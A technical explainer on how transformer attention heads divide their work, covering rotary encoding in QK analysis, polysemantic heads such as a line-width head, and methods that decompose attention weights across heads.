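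### One matrix again, with rotated tokens

To use one set of singular vectors at all distances, the tracing method ACC++ folds the rotations into the residual vectors. In the notation used here, Franco and colleagues replace the two vectors with

x'_dest = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q x_dest

x'_source = W_K^+ R_j W_K x_source

W_Q^+ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, which maps 64 numbers back to a residual vector so that W_Q W_Q^+ is the identity. The transformation computes the query, rotates it, and finds a residual vector that would have produced the rotated query directly. The source side works the same way. Multiplying out gives

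x'_dest^T W_QK(0) x'_source = (R_i W_Q x_dest)^T (R_j W_K x_source)

This is the exact rotary score. The method requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and be well-conditioned, because a nearly singular matrix would amplify rounding errors. Franco and colleagues checked both conditions in all the models they used.

Using one matrix simplifies the calculation but doesn't separate content from position. The same feature in the residual stream becomes a different vector at each position, so a singular direction can respond to one feature at position 10 and another at position 15.

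How a head's score splits across singular directions can depend on where the text starts. Suppose a head has one plane, its two singular directions correspond to the plane's two coordinates, and the rotated query and key are both (1, 0). The first direction then accounts for the whole score. Adding enough text at the beginning to turn both vectors by 90 degrees leaves the score unchanged, but the second direction now accounts for all of it. This may make signals harder to describe in rotary models. Consistent with this, a smaller share of ACC++ signals passed the interpretability test in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B than in GPT-2 Small, which has no rotations, but the three models differ in many other ways.

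### Leaving some dimensions unrotated

A purely content-based term returns if a head rotates only some of its dimensions. Phi-1 rotates 32 of the 64 dimensions in each head, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotates 64 of 192. The numerator of the score is then an exact sum:

x_dest^T W_QK^c x_source + sum over rotated planes of a b cos(ωΔ + φ)

W_QK^c is the product of the unrotated rows of W_Q and W_K. The first term is the same at every distance, so we can expand W_QK^c to the vocabulary or decompose it into singular vectors as if the model had no rotations. The rotations also don't restrict the choice of basis for the unrotated dimensions, so in Phi-1 any invertible 32 by 32 matrix can mix them.

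The second term depends on content as well as distance, so the two terms don't fully separate content from position. Replacing the query and key in the rotated planes with their averages gives a part that depends only on distance, and the remainder depends on both. If the remainder is small in a particular head, the sum of the first term and the positional part approximates the head's scores well.

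DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention keeps the rotated part separate because a rotation between a head's query and key matrices would prevent the model from merging them into one matrix that works at every distance. The model calculates an unrotated content score from its compressed token vectors and adds a score from a small rotary query and key. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all 16 heads in a layer share the same rotary key, so only their rotary queries can give them different positional preferences.

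*You Need Better Attention Priors* adds a positional term that doesn't depend on the lengths of the content vectors, so a head can favour certain positions even when the content score is zero.

An unrotated content term can still depend on distance if the model stores distant tokens differently. The model in *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a larger compressed vector for recent tokens and a smaller one for the rest, along with a separate rotary key. When a token leaves the recent window, the model starts computing its content score from the smaller vector, so the score can change. Compared with ordinary latent attention, this design reduced the average memory for stored tokens by 68.8% at a context of 8,000 tokens, with similar prediction quality.

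## Heads with several jobs, and jobs spread over several heads

An attention head has room for several unrelated rules for where to look, in W_QK, and what to move, in W_OV, because the rank of each matrix can be as high as d_head. Several heads can also share one job, because a layer adds up their outputs. The simplest way to study attention is still to assume that each head has one rule of each kind.

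### The line-width head

Emails, code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to work out the width from earlier lines, even though its input is tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One early head attends from each newline to the previous one and computes the width of the line between them, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer.

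When Luger and colleagues looked at this head on ordinary text, they found that it has two other jobs:

| Job | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Line widths | A newline | The previous newline |

These three jobs covered most of the examples they saw.

A single QK matrix can hold all three rules as a sum. Suppose three of its rows stand for "three-digit number", "end of a word" and "newline" in the destination token, and three of its columns stand for "the token 1", "start of a word" and "newline" in the source token. If these rows are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), each correct pair scores 5, and a newline attending to "1" scores 0. The rules use only three of the head's dimensions. They also apply to different destination tokens, so they should rarely compete in the same softmax.

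A head that acts on different tokens isn't necessarily doing different jobs, because it may treat them alike. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head wrote the longest vectors, and collected its queries, keys and the vectors it wrote. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each of the three sets. In all three, the first few directions separated years, words and newlines into clusters.

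They treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions that vary most may have no effect on attention. Suppose a head's queries are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and all its keys have 0 in the first coordinate. PCA would show two clusters far apart, but both queries give every key the same score. Jobs can also differ only along directions that vary little, which a PCA plot leaves out. In addition, the coordinates for queries and keys can be changed without changing the scores, and stretching one coordinate can change which directions vary most. This coordinate problem doesn't affect the vectors the head writes, because they are in the residual stream.

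Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they haven't carried out. They would replace the head with three new ones, each doing one job, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Each new head would have its own softmax, so it would probably need a default token to attend to when its job wasn't needed.

The head's job is clearly identified, but Luger and colleagues don't explain why it attends strongly to the "1" only for years up to 1986.

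### Polysemantic heads

Researchers call a component with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. The term is usually discussed with superposition, where a model spreads features over shared components to represent more of them. In an MLP neuron, the two occur together. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to both years and newlines, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write information about years along one direction and about newlines along another, so later layers can distinguish them from that head alone. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

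Polysemantic heads complicate ablation studies. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so we can infer from the damage that the head matters but not what it does.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a possible second example, head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B. One pair of its singular vectors links holiday words such as "pumpkin" with words for seasonal events such as "Halloween", while others seem to locate positions. This is weaker evidence than the clusters in the line-width head, because a score adds up the contributions of all the singular vectors. A head that looked for holiday words in certain positions would therefore show both kinds of vector while doing only one job.

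### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues traced several heads in a multiple-choice question that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but they didn't expect this to be the heads' only role. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples where it was most active was a multiple-choice question. Under PCA, the head's queries, keys and written vectors each formed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters.

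A head could have several jobs even if a PCA plot shows no clusters, so Luger and colleagues looked at features. The head relies on different features in different kinds of text. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment labels. The head might therefore have many separate rules of the same form.

To investigate this, they passed the "correct answer" feature through W_K and looked for other features that came out close to it. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in a wider range of texts. These features are almost perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, so their closeness comes from W_K. For example, the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but if W_K has the single row (1, 1, 0), both produce the key 1 and get the same score from any given query. Luger and colleagues saw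 the same merging on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

These comparisons use cosines between keys or between queries, which depend partly on the head's coordinates. Multiplying each key feature by the full W_QK before comparing would avoid this dependence, since the results are vectors in the residual stream.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they don't have a description precise enough to test on more examples. How many jobs a head has depends on how broad a description we accept. "Attends to a related token" would cover all three jobs of the line-width head, but it wouldn't help us predict where that head attends in a new text.

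### Several heads, one estimate

Several heads also share part of the work of deciding when to break a line. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far and the line width as points on curves in the residual stream. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the QK matrices of certain heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, much as a previous-token head can rotate position vectors. The attention score is then high when the number of characters left is within a certain range.

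Different heads respond to different ranges, and together they give a more precise estimate. As an invented example, if one head responds when 0 to 10 characters are left and another when 5 to 20 are left, both respond only when 5 to 10 are left.

Luger and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because each head is understandable by itself. They suspect that some jobs become clear only when we look at several heads together, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

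### Splitting weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues start from the weights of a whole layer instead of its individual heads. Their model has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six heads per layer, a d_model of 768 and a d_head of 128. Stacking a layer's six query matrices gives one 768 by 768 matrix, which they write as a sum of rank-one parts. Each part reads one direction of the residual stream and can add to the queries of all six heads. They split the key, value, output and MLP matrices in the same way.

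Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, the parts needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows. The training chooses them by how they affect the model's predictions:

1. The parts have to add up to the original matrix. A remainder makes up any difference, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Another penalty keeps the number of necessary parts low.
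3. The method shrinks parts that the network considers unnecessary and checks that the model's predictions hardly change. A part rated 0 can shrink by any amount, while a part rated 1 stays as it is.
4. Some of these reductions are random. Others are adversarial, which means that an optimizer searches for the combination that changes the predictions most.

Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they look unnecessary if we only remove them together. The adversary can remove just one, which shifts the logit by 3, so the method has to treat both as necessary. The adversary also prevents the method from creating a special part for every text, because it could switch on parts made for other texts, in any combination, and disturb the prediction.

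The resulting decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 are necessary at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues focus their analysis of attention on layer 1 (counting from zero), where 15 query parts and 48 key parts are in use.

For one head, let query part c read the direction r_c and add a multiple of the vector u_c to the query. Let key part d read s_d and add a multiple of w_d to the key. The model uses rotary encoding, so the numerator of the attention score at distance Δ is

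sum over c and d of (r_c · x_dest) (u_c^T R(Δ) w_d) (s_d · x_source)

Each pair of a query part and a key part has one term, and layer 1 has 720 such pairs. All six heads share the directions r_c and s_d. The middle factor differs between heads and determines how much each pair counts at each distance.

For example, suppose the destination contains 2 units of r_c and the source contains 1 unit of s_d. If the middle factor at distance 1 is 3 in one head and 0.5 in another, the pair adds 6 to the first head's score and 1 to the second's. If the first head's factor is −1 at distance 10, the same pair lowers that head's score by 2 at that distance.

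### A previous-token rule in several heads

Head 1 in layer 1 looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with an average of about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and one pair of parts, query part 316 and key part 329, is largely responsible for this in all of them. The query part is necessary at 96.7% of tokens and the key part at 99.8%. Because both are almost always active, their term can act as a nearly fixed preference for certain distances. In head 1 and several other heads, this term is strongly positive for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.

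Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing query parts. Without part 316, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts made no distinguishable difference. Part 316 also interacts with other key parts, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of its pairing with part 329. But subtracting only that pair's term from the attention scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

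Part 316 has a second job together with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair makes heads attend to the boundaries between phrases, sentences or lines. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend only to fairly recent ones. The pair is also active in head 1, so head 1 has several jobs and shares each of them with other heads.

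Some jobs are concentrated in fewer heads. Query part 308 responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs such as "seem", and the key parts it interacts with most strongly respond to "it" and "there". These interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent in the other heads. They link "is" to "it" in phrases such as "it is unusual", but sometimes also to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

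Several heads attend to the previous token, but they seem to read largely different information from it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read and write, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary more. They left out head 4, which hardly takes part in this job. The subspaces the heads read overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and those they write overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. One head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so sharing the job may let the model move more information.

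Bushnaq and colleagues call this pattern only weakly suggestive. We would also expect an overlap close to chance if each head had learned its OV matrix independently of the others, so the comparison doesn't show that the heads divide the information between them.

### How much a small model can tell us

The ablations show that a language model trained on real text can spread an attention rule over several heads, but not how common this is in large models. Bushnaq and colleagues studied three kinds of attention behaviour, mostly in one layer of a very small model. The parts in their analysis can span all six heads by design, so finding some of a part's weight in every head is only weak evidence that the heads share a job.

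The decomposition is also imperfect. When the model keeps only the parts with an importance above zero, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The adversary can also still change the model's predictions greatly if it searches for long enough, with the KL divergence from the original predictions rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts do matter, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness might exclude good explanations too.

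Even a rank-one part can have two jobs. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that seemed to do one thing when the residual vector had a large positive component along the direction the part reads, and something unrelated when that component was large and negative. They added a penalty on parts that are necessary at many tokens, which encourages the method to separate such jobs.

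### Features that several heads carry

Jermyn and colleagues looked for shared jobs by training replacements for attention layers. Their first design was a layer with many more heads than the original, which learned to produce the same output from the same input. For each new head, they added the penalty

(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β

where the bars stand for the sum of a matrix's singular values, and β is between 1/2 and 1. Its purpose is to separate unrelated jobs without breaking up a single complex one.

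Two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one singular value of 1 in W_QK and one in W_OV. Putting them in separate heads gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single head doing both has singular values that sum to 2 in each matrix, so its penalty is (2 × 2)^β = 4^β, which is more than 2 if β is above 1/2. An induction head that matches along 10 directions and copies along 10 others, with all singular values equal to 1, has a penalty of (10 × 10)^β = 100^β. Splitting it into rank-one heads would require one for each pair of matching and copying directions, or 100 heads with a total penalty of 100. Keeping it whole gives a lower penalty if β is below 1.

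The replacement layer learned some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction. But the results were messy, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't overcome the difficulties in training the layer.

Their second design, the multi-token transcoder, keeps the original attention patterns and learns features that can combine them. Each feature reads one direction at the source and writes one direction at the destination. It also has a list of numbers ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on, one for each head in the layer, which determine how it moves:

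weight from source j to destination i = ℓ_1 A^1_ij + ℓ_2 A^2_ij + …

If a feature has the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 for two heads, and those heads attend to a source token with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the feature moves from that token with a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. The numbers can also be negative. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because softmax weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for, but suggest the features may detect changes from one token to the next.

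They trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly the same numbers.

To test whether features really need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often moved between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. The evidence comes from a larger model than Bushnaq and colleagues' result, but it is less direct, because combining heads can help a transcoder even if the model doesn't use them as a unit.

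A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, which suggests some sharing between the layers. But both layers read a residual stream that carries much of the same information forward, so a joint autoencoder could need fewer active features even if the heads use that information for unrelated jobs.

None of these methods fully explains attention in a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

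### The split without whole heads

The separation between where to look and what to move doesn't require whole heads as units. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, the query and key parts affect only the attention scores, and the value and output parts affect only what moves once the pattern is fixed. For one head, let value part e read t_e and add a multiple of y_e to the value, and let output part f read g_f from the result and write z_f. Then

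W_OV = sum over e and f of z_f (g_f · y_e) t_e^T

This has the same form as the sum for the scores but has no rotation, so the strength of a value-output pair doesn't depend on distance. The features of a multi-token transcoder have the same split. A feature's head numbers determine where it moves information from, and its read and write directions determine what it moves.

The split also applies to groups of heads. If several heads have the same attention pattern A, together they write

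A_ij (W_OV^1 + W_OV^2 + …) x_j

from source j to destination i. They act like one larger head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs. If the five previous-token heads in the small model had identical patterns, this matrix could have a rank of up to 5 × 128 = 640, compared with 128 for one head. Their real patterns differ, so this is only an approximation.

However, whole heads still matter for the softmax, because each head normalizes its own scores. Suppose a head can attend to ten sources. Two pairs of parts each add 4 to the score of the same source, and the other nine sources score 0. Either pair alone would give that source a weight of 0.86, and both together give it 0.997, so we can't assign each pair a fixed share of the weight.

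A head also has only one attention weight for each source, whichever rule produced it, and this weight applies to everything W_OV reads there. When the line-width head attends from "776" to "1", it moves whatever W_OV reads at "1". Its jobs can produce different outputs only if the residual vectors at "1", at the beginnings of words and at newlines differ along the directions that W_OV reads.
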